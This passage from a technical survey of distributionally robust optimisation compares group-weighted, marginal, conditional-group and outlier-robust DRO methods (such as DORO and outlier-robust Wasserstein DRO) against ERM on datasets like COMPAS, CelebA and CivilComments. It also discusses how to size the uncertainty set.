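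They tested the method with linear classifiers and a KL radius of 0.5. In eight datasets the class proportions could change, and in four the categories were finer subdivisions of the classes. The table gives error rates in per cent, averaged over 50 random splits of the data. The shifted error is the worst case over the permitted category proportions. The averages over datasets are calculated from the reported results.

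| Data and categories | Ordinary error, ERM | Ordinary error, example weights | Ordinary error, category weights | Shifted error, ERM | Shifted error, example weights | Shifted error, category weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, classes | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Phishing, classes | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Satimage, classes | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
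| Letter, subcategories | 17.5 | 28.0 | 34.2 | 52.1 | 60.1 | 43.0 |
| Mean of eight, classes | 18.3 | 20.3 | 23.0 | 34.0 | 34.2 | 26.0 |
| Mean of four, subcategories | 21.6 | 26.6 | 28.9 | 43.1 | 46.8 | 36.1 |

Reweighting individual examples gave a higher ordinary error than ERM in all twelve comparisons. By the theorem, its worst-case error over the original ball, which it was designed to reduce, must have been at least as high as ERM's. Hu and colleagues suspect that the steeper loss made the method too sensitive to outliers.

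Category weights did make DRO more robust to the specified shift, but they generally lowered average accuracy. With classes as categories, the shifted error fell by an average of 8 points and the ordinary error rose by almost 5. With subcategories, the shifted error fell and the ordinary error rose by about 7 points each. On Letter, the ordinary error nearly doubled. On Satimage with class categories, it rose by 7 points with no gain under the shift, whereas on Phishing both errors fell slightly.

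The result also depends on how the categories are chosen. If they are too broad, a shift within one category falls outside the uncertainty set, as with the blond men in glasses in the CelebA experiment. If they are so fine that each contains a single example, the method reduces to the original one. If they are unrelated to the model's mistakes, their losses are similar and the adversary gains little by reweighting them, so training stays close to ERM.

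### Letting only the inputs change

Sometimes nobody can name the groups, but it is reasonable to assume that the relationship between inputs and labels will stay the same. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, propose marginal DRO for this case. It protects against every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data, as long as the subpopulation differs only in its inputs. If $\bar\ell(\theta; x)$ is the expected loss at input $x$, averaged over the labels that can occur there, the objective is

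$$\min_{\theta,\eta} \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\max(\bar\ell(\theta; x) - \eta,\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

This is the CVaR of the expected loss at each input, whereas ordinary CVaR training, called joint DRO here, uses the loss on each individual example. Only the joint adversary can exploit random labels. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of cases at every input, only because the labels are noisy. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the joint adversary can select a fifth of the data that contains all the errors, which gives a worst-case error of 50%. The marginal adversary can only choose inputs, and every input has an error of 10%, so the worst-case error is also 10%.

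The two objectives are equal when the input determines the label, as it nearly does for clear photographs. In that case, marginal DRO needs a further assumption to restrict the adversary.

DRO against covariate shift usually needs an assumption to estimate the expected loss at each input. If several people have labelled each input, one can average the losses over their labels. When each input has only one label, Duchi and colleagues assume that similar inputs have similar expected losses. Their method smooths the losses over neighbouring examples before looking for the worst subpopulation. A smoothness constant $L$ controls how quickly the adversary's weights may change from one input to another. At $L = 0$ the method reduces to ERM, and as $L$ grows it approaches joint DRO.

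They tested the method on the COMPAS dataset, where a model predicts whether a convicted person will reoffend. They divided the test data in seven ways, such as by sex or whether a person was young, and recorded the error on the worse half of each division. ERM's error ranged from 37.5% to 44.6%. The two versions of joint DRO had errors 1.2 to 10.9 points higher than ERM's. Marginal DRO with $L = 0.001$ had errors 1.1 to 2.6 points lower than ERM's in six divisions and 0.4 points higher in the seventh.

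These gains are small, with margins of error of about one point, and came from settings close to ERM. An earlier version, *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, also reports results for larger constants. At $L = 100$, the error was 2.7 to 10.1 points higher than ERM's, almost as high as with joint DRO. On this dataset, much of the benefit came from limiting the adversary. Neither version reports overall accuracy on COMPAS, so the loss in average accuracy is unknown.

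In another test, the models learned from 13 people's ratings of how similar pairs of words are. All the methods had a low average error, but ERM's error was very high on about 5% of the test pairs. Joint DRO cut that error by nearly half, and marginal DRO reduced it further. In a third test, models trained on red wines predicted the quality of white wines. This shift probably violates the assumption of a fixed relationship, but marginal DRO still had a lower loss than ERM and joint DRO, both on white wines as a whole and on their worst subgroups.

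The user has to choose $\alpha$ as well as $L$. An imprecise $\alpha$ did little harm in a simulation where the true minority share was 15% but training assumed at least 30%. The model's loss stayed within 1.2 times that of a model built with knowledge of the two groups. The number of inputs matters more. With 50 inputs and 100 examples, marginal DRO did worse than joint DRO on the hardest 5% of cases, but with more than 1,000 examples it did better than both joint DRO and ERM.

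A more serious error is to assume a fixed relationship between inputs and labels when an unmeasured factor affects the labels. In the COMPAS data, income or place of residence might affect reoffending and also differ between racial groups. People with the same recorded inputs would then have different risks in different groups, which the marginal adversary could not represent. Duchi and colleagues therefore add a bound $\delta$ on how much the unmeasured factor can change the expected loss at any input. Setting $\delta$ to zero gives marginal DRO, and a very large $\delta$ gives joint DRO. In their simulations, larger values of $\delta$ worked better when the unmeasured factor had a stronger effect, but a user would have to set $\delta$ without observing that factor.

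### Mixing the labelling rules of known sources

A hospital may have labelled records from several other hospitals and unlabelled records of its own patients. It then knows which inputs will occur but not how they relate to the labels. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, study this situation. Their method, conditional group DRO, keeps the input distribution $Q_X$ of the new site fixed and lets the adversary mix the sources' rules for assigning labels:

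$$\min_\theta \max_{\gamma} \sum_{l} \gamma_l \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q_X}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P^{(l)}_{Y|X}}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)], \qquad \gamma_l \ge 0, \;\; \sum_l \gamma_l = 1.$$

Here $P^{(l)}_{Y|X}$ is the distribution of labels for a given input in source $l$. Group DRO also mixes the sources' inputs, so it might protect against a mix of patients that the new hospital never sees. The two methods are the same when all sources have the same input distribution.

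Suppose patients with a certain test result have a 20% chance of disease at one hospital and 40% at the other. The adversary can choose any chance between these values. If this is the only result that occurs, the robust prediction under the cross-entropy loss is 0.4, the permitted value closest to 0.5. If the chance at the new hospital is actually 20%, the expected loss is 0.59, compared with 0.50 for the correct prediction of 0.2. The robust prediction is still too conservative for that hospital, but the range set by the two sources keeps it from rising to 0.5.

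In a simulation with two sources, Guo and colleagues varied the first source's share of the training data from 10% to 90%. Conditional group DRO always had a lower worst-case risk than group DRO and ERM. The comparison favours conditional group DRO because only that method optimises over the uncertainty set used to measure the risk.

The method requires labelled records marked by source and a large sample of unlabelled inputs from the new site. The sources must also include the kinds of patients that the new site sees, because otherwise their labels provide no information about those patients. When the input distributions differ, the algorithm estimates both the label probabilities in each source and how much more common each input is at the new site. It combines the estimates so that the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors, so a good estimate of one can partly make up for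 a poor estimate of the other.

Such corrections don't help if the new site's labelling rule is not a mixture of the sources' rules. If 60% of its patients with that test result have the disease, the true distribution lies outside the set and the guarantee doesn't apply. Frogner and colleagues also used unlabelled data to fix the input distribution, but they limited the labels with a Wasserstein ball. Their set could include a 60% chance of disease if the radius was large enough, but the model would then be more cautious.

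### When the model fits every training example

Knowledge of the groups restricts the adversary, but it works through the weights given to training examples. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) show in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that these weights can leave the final model unchanged. They analyse all methods that repeatedly weight the training examples and minimise the weighted loss, including balanced group weights, CVaR, chi-square DRO and group DRO.

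The mechanism is easiest to see in linear regression with squared loss. Each training step changes the coefficients by

$$-\,\epsilon \sum_i q_i\,(\theta\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the current weight of example $i$ and $\epsilon$ is the step size. Whatever the weights, the change is a combination of the training inputs. If no input is a combination of the others, which requires at least as many coefficients as examples, exactly one model that fits all the data can be reached by such steps from a given starting point. Every method that brings the training error to zero must therefore end at this model. Zhai and colleagues prove that the error does go to zero if the steps are small and each weight settles at a positive value.

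In one experiment, a linear model with 784 coefficients was trained on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, balanced weights and group DRO all converged to the same coefficients. The result also holds approximately for very wide neural networks with squared loss. With the logistic loss, a linear model's coefficients grow without limit, but the boundary between the classes approaches the one farthest from the nearest training examples, regardless of the weights.

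Zhai and colleagues' result goes further than the earlier observation that a network with zero training loss is optimal for both ERM and group DRO. Two objectives can share many optimal models, and the result shows that training also selects the same one. Hu and colleagues' theorem applies at any level of training error but fails once examples in a category must share a weight, whereas Zhai and colleagues' result applies even when the categories are correct.

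Regularisation changes the outcome only if it noticeably raises the training loss. For wide networks with squared loss, if the training loss stays below $\varepsilon$, the predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most $O(\sqrt{\varepsilon})$. This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that group DRO needed strong regularisation or early stopping.

The theorems assume linear models or very wide networks, and training without early stopping. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can help on what they call easy tasks, but cite studies of more realistic datasets in which reweighting still did not significantly improve on ERM. But the claim in their title is too broad for regularised training, where group DRO has greatly improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA.

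*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), which appeared a month before their paper, offers a way to make the weights matter even when a classifier fits all its training data. It replaces the logistic loss with one that falls more slowly. Let $m$ be an example's margin, meaning how far its score is on the correct side of the boundary. For large margins the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and giving the example a weight $w$ has the same effect as reducing its margin by $\log w$:

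$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\log w)}.$$

A weight of 100 is thus worth a fixed 4.6 units of margin, which becomes negligible as the margins grow. If the loss instead falls as $1/m^{a}$ for some positive $a$, a weight of $w$ has the same effect as dividing the margin by $w^{1/a}$. With $a = 2$, a weight of 100 divides the margin by 10 however large the margin becomes, so the weights keep influencing the boundary. Zhai and colleagues say that their theorem extends this result for linear classifiers to methods whose weights change during training, provided that the weights settle at positive values. Because the weights still affect the boundary under the polynomial loss, average accuracy can fall again.

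Zhai and colleagues also suggest adjusting the model's scores to require larger margins for small groups. They note that multiplying the scores can change the final classifier, whereas adding a constant affects only the path of training. Finally, they suggest collecting more data or starting from a pretrained model. In the cases they analyse, the final model depends on the training examples and the starting point, so changing either can help even when reweighting the examples cannot.

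## Why do robust models concentrate on noisy examples, and how can this be prevented?

DRO gives extra weight to the examples with the highest losses, and examples with wrong labels or recording errors tend to have high losses. Robust training can therefore make a model fit errors in its data, which lowers average accuracy without protecting any real group. The usual remedy is to remove the most extreme examples or give them less weight, but some of them may come from a rare group.

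### One wrong record in a hundred

Suppose 100 readings should all be 0, but someone recorded one as 10. The model again predicts one constant under squared loss. ERM predicts the mean, 0.1.

CVaR with $\alpha = 0.05$ minimises the mean loss on the worst five readings. For any prediction below 5, these are the wrong reading and four of the zeros, and the best prediction for them is their mean, 2. The wrong reading is 1% of the data but 20% of the readings that determine the prediction. If training drops the reading with the highest loss before applying CVaR, only zeros remain and the prediction is 0.

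| Training | Prediction | Loss on each zero | Loss on the reading of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.1 | 0.01 | 98 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| CVaR after dropping the worst reading | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A more cautious setting makes the prediction worse. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the prediction is 5, halfway between the wrong reading and the correct value. Other reweighting sets have the same weakness. For example, at the ERM prediction, the adversary in a chi-square ball of radius 1 gives the wrong reading about 11 times its usual weight.

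### Removing the hardest examples, then adding errors

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested whether such examples explain DRO's poor results on real data. They trained a small neural network on the 5,049 training examples in COMPAS, the reoffending dataset. On the original data, CVaR and chi-square DRO had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, and both accuracies jumped up and down during training. The training and test losses fell steadily, however, so the optimisation was working.

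They then trained an ERM model, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this with a fresh model on the rest until they had removed 1,000 examples in five rounds. On the remaining 4,049, both DRO methods performed well and their accuracy was stable. Finally, they flipped 20% of the labels in this cleaned dataset. ERM became only slightly worse, but the two DRO methods again became unstable and much less accurate.

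The removal step is weaker evidence about errors than the label flips. Even the best models in the paper are wrong on about 30% of COMPAS cases, so the hardest fifth of the training data probably includes many correct records of people whose outcomes differed from the prediction. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove good examples and keep bad ones. The flipped labels, however, are certainly noise, and they harmed DRO far more than ERM.

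Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that noisy samples also reduce the accuracy of DRO-based recommendation systems, so the problem is not limited to small tabular datasets.

### How DORO trims the data

DORO, short for distributional and outlier robust optimisation, assumes that the training distribution is a mixture

$$P_{\text{train}} = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon \tilde P,$$

where $P$ is the clean distribution, $\tilde P$ can be anything, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of outliers. The method minimises the worst-case risk after the most favourable removal of a share $\varepsilon$ of the data:

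$$\min_\theta\; \min_{P'} \Big\{ \max_{Q \in \mathcal U(P')} \mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;x,y)] \;:\; P_{\text{train}} = (1-\varepsilon)P' + \varepsilon \tilde P' \text{ for some } \tilde P' \Big\}.$$

For a given model, the most favourable removal takes out the examples with the highest losses. The adversary then reweights the rest. In practice, the algorithm works on one batch at a time:

1. It calculates the loss on every example in the batch and sorts the losses.
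2. It sets aside the highest share $\varepsilon$ of them.
3. It finds the threshold $\eta$ that gives the worst-case risk on the remaining examples.
4. It changes the model's parameters by one gradient step to reduce that risk.

With a batch of 200, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, CVaR-DORO ignores the two examples with the highest loss and trains on roughly the next 20. It sorts each batch anew, so an example ignored early in training can be used later if its loss falls. The COMPAS clean-up, by contrast, deleted examples permanently and required repeated retraining.

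The user must choose $\varepsilon$, since the true share of outliers is unknown. In theory, $\varepsilon$ only has to be at least as large as the true share, but a larger value discards more good data.

Zhai and colleagues prove that DORO comes close to the lowest worst-case risk achievable on the clean distribution. If the loss has a bounded fourth moment on that distribution, the gap is at most of order $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ for CVaR and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ for chi-square DRO. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these factors are about 0.03 and 0.32, each multiplied by a different constant. No method given only the contaminated data can achieve better rates in general. The slower rate for chi-square DRO suggests that it is harder to protect against outliers.

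### Results on three datasets

Zhai and colleagues ran their main experiments on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments, a set of 269,038 online comments that a model classifies as toxic or not. They trained a ResNet-18 on CelebA and BERT on the comments. They measured worst-group accuracy over four overlapping groups on COMPAS and 16 on each of the other two datasets, so the CelebA figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones for four groups. The table gives mean test accuracy in per cent over five or ten runs.

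| Method | COMPAS, average | COMPAS, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | Comments, average | Comments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.3 | 68.8 | 95.0 | 53.9 | 92.0 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.5 | 68.2 | 82.8 | 66.4 | 89.1 | 63.9 |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.4 | 69.1 | 92.9 | 72.2 | 90.5 | 68.0 |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.9 | 67.3 | 83.9 | 67.8 | 90.1 | 65.6 |
| Chi-square DORO | 69.6 | 69.2 | 82.2 | 68.3 | 90.1 | 67.2 |

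The largest improvement is on CelebA. CVaR-DORO recovered 10 of the 12 points of average accuracy that CVaR lost relative to ERM, and it also raised worst-group accuracy by almost 6 points. The remaining 2-point loss is about the same as that of group DRO on CelebA in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

The chi-square results on CelebA don't support Zhai and colleagues' claim that DORO consistently improves both average and worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy fell from 83.9% to 82.2%, and the worst group's gain of 0.6 points is well within the margin of error. The main benefit there was stability, as the standard deviation of average accuracy across training epochs fell from 8.9 points to 1.6. For CVaR, it fell from 11.5 points to 4.0.

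Trimming may not explain the whole recovery with CVaR. In a separate CelebA test with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.2, raising $\varepsilon$ from zero slightly lowered average accuracy. Average accuracy generally rose with $\alpha$, and the best $\alpha$ was 0.1 for plain CVaR but 0.25 for CVaR-DORO at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Some of the 10-point recovery therefore probably came from the larger $\alpha$, which makes the adversary milder. The same effect might explain the chi-square result, because the best $\alpha$ there fell from 0.3 to 0.25 with trimming.

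The results also depend on group labels, although training did not use them. For each method, Zhai and colleagues chose the settings and the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy, using a validation set with known groups to choose the epoch. They call this an oracle strategy. They also tried several selection rules without group labels, such as choosing the model with the lowest CVaR, but found none satisfactory. When accuracy swings by 10 points between epochs, a poor selection rule could easily cancel the benefit of trimming.

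### Using the position of an example among its neighbours

Trimming uses only the size of the loss. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Geometry-Calibrated DRO*, also use the geometry of the data. They identify excessive focus on noisy samples as a probable root cause of DRO's over-pessimism, which they describe as low-confidence predictions, poor parameter estimates and poor generalisation. Their regression method adds calibration terms to the DRO objective to reduce the influence of noise.

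A simplified calculation shows how geometry can help. Suppose an example has a loss of 100 and its neighbours, the examples with similar inputs, have losses near 0. If a calibration term reduces the adversary's gain from each example by half the difference between that example's loss and its neighbours' average, the adversary gains only about 50 from this one. It still gains 100 from a member of a rare group whose neighbours also have losses of 100. The term therefore gives the adversary an incentive to put weight on groups of hard examples rather than isolated ones.

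Liu and colleagues connect their objective to the Helmholtz free energy of statistical physics, which is energy minus temperature times entropy. If energy is the negative loss, an adversary that minimises free energy puts more weight on examples with high loss, while the entropy term spreads the weight over many examples. With entropy as the only extra term, the weights are proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\gamma}$, as with a KL ball, and $\gamma$ acts as the temperature.

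In the example with 100 readings, a model that predicts 0 has a loss of 100 on the wrong reading. That reading receives 36% of the weight at a temperature of 25 and 2.7% at a temperature of 100. Entropy therefore limits how much weight the adversary can put on an error, but it limits the weight on a genuine rare case just as much. Only the geometric information can be used to treat the two differently.

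To train the model, Liu and colleagues approximate the adversary's choice with a gradient flow in Wasserstein space, which changes the distribution gradually. They bound the approximation's error ratio and report that the method outperformed conventional DRO methods in their experiments. Extending the geometric idea to classification would need care, because neighbouring examples near a class boundary can correctly have different labels and very different losses.

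### Outliers in a Wasserstein ball

An outlier harms Wasserstein DRO by moving the centre of the ball. In the example, 1% of the probability has to move by 10 to turn the recorded data into the correct data, so the average movement is 0.1. If someone had typed 10,000 instead, the average movement would be 100. A ball wide enough to contain the correct distribution would then be so large that the adversary could change the other readings almost arbitrarily.

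Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, separate the two kinds of error. They assume that small shifts have moved the data by a Wasserstein distance of at most $\rho$, and that arbitrary corruption has then replaced up to a share $\varepsilon$ of it. They measure distance after removing the share $\varepsilon$ of probability that is most expensive to move:

$$W^{\varepsilon}(\hat P, Q) = \min_{P'} \big\{ W(P', Q) : P' \text{ differs from } \hat P \text{ in at most a share } \varepsilon \text{ of its probability} \big\}.$$

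With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the distance between the recorded and correct readings is zero whether the wrong entry is 10 or 10,000, so a small ball can contain the correct distribution.

Under the new distance, a distribution that puts 1% of its probability at an arbitrarily distant point still counts as close to the data, because the distance leaves out that 1%. The worst-case risk under squared loss would then be infinite for every model. To prevent this, Nietert and colleagues require every distribution in the set to satisfy a moment condition, such as a limit on its variance in every direction. The adversary can still place a few outliers, but not too far away.

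If the covariance is bounded in this way, their method's excess loss on the clean distribution is at most of order

$$\rho + \sqrt{d\,\varepsilon},$$

multiplied by how quickly the best model's loss changes as the data move, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. In simple regression problems, by contrast, contamination can make the excess loss of ordinary Wasserstein DRO infinite. With 1% outliers, the second term is about 0.3 in ten dimensions and 3.2 in a thousand. It improves if the loss depends on the data through only a few linear combinations, because the number of combinations then replaces $d$.

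The method needs a rough estimate of the mean that is resistant to outliers. With that estimate, the problem becomes convex for suitable losses. In simple regression and classification tasks with contaminated data, the method did better than ordinary Wasserstein DRO. Unlike DORO, it also protects against small movements of the data, but the user has to choose a radius as well as an outlier share and assume that the moment condition holds.

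### Contamination that appears after training

The training data may instead be clean, with unusual cases appearing only when the model is in use. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, address this problem, which calls for adding hard cases to the uncertainty set. ("Credal" refers to a set of plausible probability distributions.) If an adversary can replace a share $\varepsilon$ of future cases with anything, the worst-case risk is

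$$(1-\varepsilon)\times\text{mean loss} \;+\; \varepsilon\times\text{highest possible loss}.$$

The second term is infinite for squared loss on unbounded data. Chen and colleagues therefore learn a bulk set, a region that contains most of the data, and restrict the adversary's cases to that region. They separately bound the effect of everything outside it.

In the example with 100 readings, suppose the bulk set runs from −1 to 1. The training average then leaves out the reading of 10, and the extreme cases are symmetric around 0, so the prediction is 0. If the bulk set runs from 0 to 10, a contamination share of 5% gives a prediction of about 0.6. The method can reduce the effect of errors in the training data only if they fall outside the bulk set.

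Chen and colleagues construct the region by first using part of the data to define a score for how far an example lies from the centre. They then use another part to find the smallest cut-off that, with high confidence, includes the required share of the population. The number of examples in this second part limits the share they can certify. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, their formula can certify at most about 95.7% of the population.

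In one test, linear models trained on house prices in eastern California were used to predict prices in the west. The mean absolute error was about \$107,000 with the new method, \$123,000 with Wasserstein DRO and \$127,000 with ERM. In an inventory problem, the method also had the best balance between average cost and its variability when 10% or 20% of test cases were sudden surges in demand. Without surges, a large $\varepsilon$ made the method too conservative, but at its best setting it did about as well as the best alternatives.

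A test on CivilComments combines the contamination term with group DRO and measures the average and worst-group accuracy of a linear classifier with fixed text features.

| Method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.1 | 2.2 |
| CVaR | 83.5 | 23.0 |
| Group DRO | 77.0 | 45.6 |
| Group DRO on the bulk set | 76.8 | 45.3 |
| Group DRO on the bulk set, with contamination | 82.8 | 51.6 |

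Filtering the training data to the bulk set changed almost nothing by itself, so the improvement came from the penalty on the highest loss. The combined method recovered nearly half of the 12 points of average accuracy that group DRO lost. Surprisingly, a larger uncertainty set raised average accuracy, perhaps because the extra term has a regularising effect. Chen and colleagues chose a simple classifier to compare objectives, so the gain might differ with a network like BERT.

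### A rare group can look like a set of errors

Trimming could discard data from the people DRO was meant to protect. If the reading of 10 in the first example is genuine, the trimmed model has the highest loss on it of the three models. The 100 recorded numbers are the same whether that reading is genuine or an error, so no algorithm given only those numbers can determine which prediction is right.

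In CelebA, blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images, so setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 allows DORO to ignore more images than the whole group contains. Zhai and colleagues found the best worst-group accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.005$, which still allows DORO to ignore as many images as make up more than half of the group, and accuracy fell when $\varepsilon$ became too large. They suggest that about 0.5% of the data may be noise. The decline at higher values could also have occurred because DORO began to ignore members of the smallest groups.

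Even so, CVaR-DORO raised worst-group accuracy, so it cannot have ignored all the hard groups throughout training. One possible reason is that members of a group share features. Once a model learns these features, the members' losses fall below those of random errors, and the trimming no longer removes them. This depends on the model making some progress on the group early in training. A network that memorises the random errors would also lower their losses, making them harder to distinguish from the group's members.

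DORO's theoretical guarantee for groups is weak when the group is small. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest group's share of the clean data and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the mean squared loss. Zhai and colleagues prove that the highest group loss is at most the larger of three times the CVaR-DORO risk and

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}.$$

But the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality already limits the loss of any such group to $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, whatever the training method. The guarantee can improve on this bound only if $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ is below $\alpha/9$, so outliers must be at least about nine times rarer than the smallest group. For a group that makes up 0.8% of CelebA, outliers would have to make up less than 0.09% of the data, but their estimated share is 0.5%.

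The other methods face the same objection. A moment condition may exclude a small group far from everyone else. A bulk set certified to contain 95.7% of the population could leave out a group that makes up 4%, although Chen and colleagues advise choosing the cut-off so that only about ten of the examples used to choose it fall outside the set.

### What could separate errors from rare groups

Group labels help most directly, because an algorithm that knows the groups can trim the same small share of each one. A limit of 1% would remove at most 14 blond men from the CelebA training set. This would fail if errors were much more common in one group than in the others. Zhai and colleagues say that trimming could extend to group DRO, but leave this for future work. In *Robust Learning of A Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) study the related theoretical problem of finding the single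 artificial neuron that performs well under the hardest reweighting of known groups when the labels contain arbitrary noise.

When the groups are unknown, neighbouring examples give some indication of whether a difficult example is an error or a member of a group. Random errors tend to be isolated, while members of a group often resemble one another. However, errors can also form clusters. The three mislabelled landbird species in Waterbirds, for example, would look like a consistent group that the model finds difficult. A person with a very rare combination of characteristics may also have no close neighbours in the data, and so be mistaken for an error.

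A second measurement or a second opinion on the label gives better evidence, since a random recording error is unlikely to happen twice, while a genuine rare case will show up again. The losses can help decide which examples to check first. On CelebA, the 0.5% of examples with the highest losses is about 814 photographs, few enough for people to inspect. They can then correct any wrong labels and keep all the photographs in the training set.

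## How large should the uncertainty set be?

The right radius depends on whether the set has to cover sampling error or a real shift in the distribution. Sampling error shrinks as data accumulate, so a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, is often large enough. The size of a future shift doesn't depend on $N$ and can't be determined from the training data alone.

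### Sampling error and real shifts

Both quantities are easy to calculate in the example where 10% of outcomes are ones. A chi-square ball around the sample includes a share $q$ of ones if its radius is at least $(q-0.1)^2/0.09$. With 1,000 observations, the true share lies within about 1.9 percentage points of the observed 10% with 95% confidence, so a radius of 0.004 covers the sampling error. Covering a later rise to 30% requires a radius of 0.44, more than 100 times as large. Ten times as many observations would reduce the first radius to 0.0004 but would not change the second.

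Most of the theory concerns sampling error. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, point out that most guarantees for DRO require the radius to vanish as the sample grows, which makes DRO a tool against overfitting and not against shifts of any real size. Kuhn and colleagues summarise an analysis by Blanchet and Shapiro that shows how the rate matters. If the radius shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{N}$, DRO behaves like ERM in large samples. At exactly that rate it acts as a regulariser whose effect is comparable to the sampling noise, and at slower rates the caution outweighs the noise. (The chi-square divergence is a squared quantity, so there the rule applies to the square root of the radius.)

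Held-out data from the same source can reveal overfitting but not a future shift in the population. Two hospitals might buy a model trained on the same records. One hospital has the same mix of patients as the training data, and the other has three times the share of minority patients. Any rule that uses only the training records gives both hospitals the same radius, although they need different ones.

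*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) shows how to learn the robustness parameters from held-out data during training, with guarantees comparable to those of an exhaustive grid search and less computation. But the learned parameters can still suit a shift only as far as the held-out data resemble it.

Li and colleagues derive a bound that shows what knowledge of the shift would be worth. Let $D$ be the Wasserstein distance between the training population and the population where the model will be used, and let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the loss can change as an example moves. The excess loss of a DRO model in the new population is at most

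$$L\,\max(D-\rho,\,0) \;+\; \text{a penalty that grows with } \rho \;+\; \text{terms that do not depend on } \rho .$$

Setting $\rho = 0$ gives the bound for ERM. Raising the radius improves the bound until the radius reaches $D$, and beyond that only the penalty grows. Comparing upper bounds doesn't prove that DRO beats ERM on a given shift, but Li and colleagues give an example in which ERM's excess loss does grow in proportion to $D$. They also note that reliable learning is generally impossible if nothing is known about the shift. One can then only decide how much caution to accept, as Frogner and colleagues do when they choose the largest radius that leaves the model confident.

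### Covering the whole distribution

Even without a shift, a Wasserstein ball that must contain the true distribution has to be very large when the data have many dimensions. If the data have light tails, the radius that achieves this with confidence $1-\beta$ is, according to *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026),

$$\rho = \left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,N}\right)^{1/\max(d,\,2)}$$

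for large enough $N$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on $d$ and the tails.

The exponent comes from how far probability must move to turn $N$ points into a smooth distribution over a cube. Each point has to spread its probability over $1/N$ of the volume, a small cube with sides of length $N^{-1/d}$, so the average distance moved is of that order. Halving the radius therefore takes four times as much data in two dimensions and 1,024 times as much in ten. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that this rate is essentially the best possible, so a sharper estimate would not make the radius shrink much faster.

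A ball of this size gives a guarantee for every loss function at once, including those nobody intends to use. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) points out that such a ball is larger than necessary for a valid bound on the loss.

### Bounding the loss, or covering the best parameters

Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, asks only that the worst-case risk exceed the true loss for the models under consideration. For a single model with a loss that changes at a rate of at most $L$, he proves that

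$$\text{true loss} \;\le\; \text{training loss} + L\sqrt{\frac{\tau t}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, where $\tau$ is smaller for more concentrated data. For losses such as the logistic loss, the worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball is the training loss plus $\rho L$, so a radius of $\sqrt{\tau t/N}$ is enough. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the exponent.

Training selects one model from many, so the bound has to hold for all of them at once. Gao adds a term for the size of the model class, which makes the radius roughly $\sqrt{k/N}$ for a smooth class with $k$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors. A more refined argument removes the dependence on dimension in some cases. The result requires light tails (no heavier than a normal distribution's, in this version), limits on how fast the loss changes with the data and the parameters, and a model class that isn't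 too rich. It also leaves a remainder of order $1/N$.

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, set a different requirement. The parameters that are best for the true distribution must also be best for at least one distribution in the ball, though the two distributions can differ in every other way. They choose the smallest radius that meets this requirement with, say, 95% confidence.

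Estimating a mean under squared loss shows how much easier this is. The best parameters are then the mean itself. Shifting every sample point by the difference between the sample mean and the true mean gives the sample the true mean. This shift is small because errors in different directions average out. The table compares the requirements for ten independent features, each with a standard normal distribution. The first row uses the typical distance between a new point and its nearest training example, and the second uses Gao's formula for ten parameters in a region of diameter 1, at about 95% confidence.

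| What the radius must achieve | 1,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| The ball contains the true distribution | at least 1.8 | at least 0.9 |
| The worst-case risk bounds the true loss of every model | 0.40 | 0.017 |
| The true mean is plausible | 0.14 | 0.004 |

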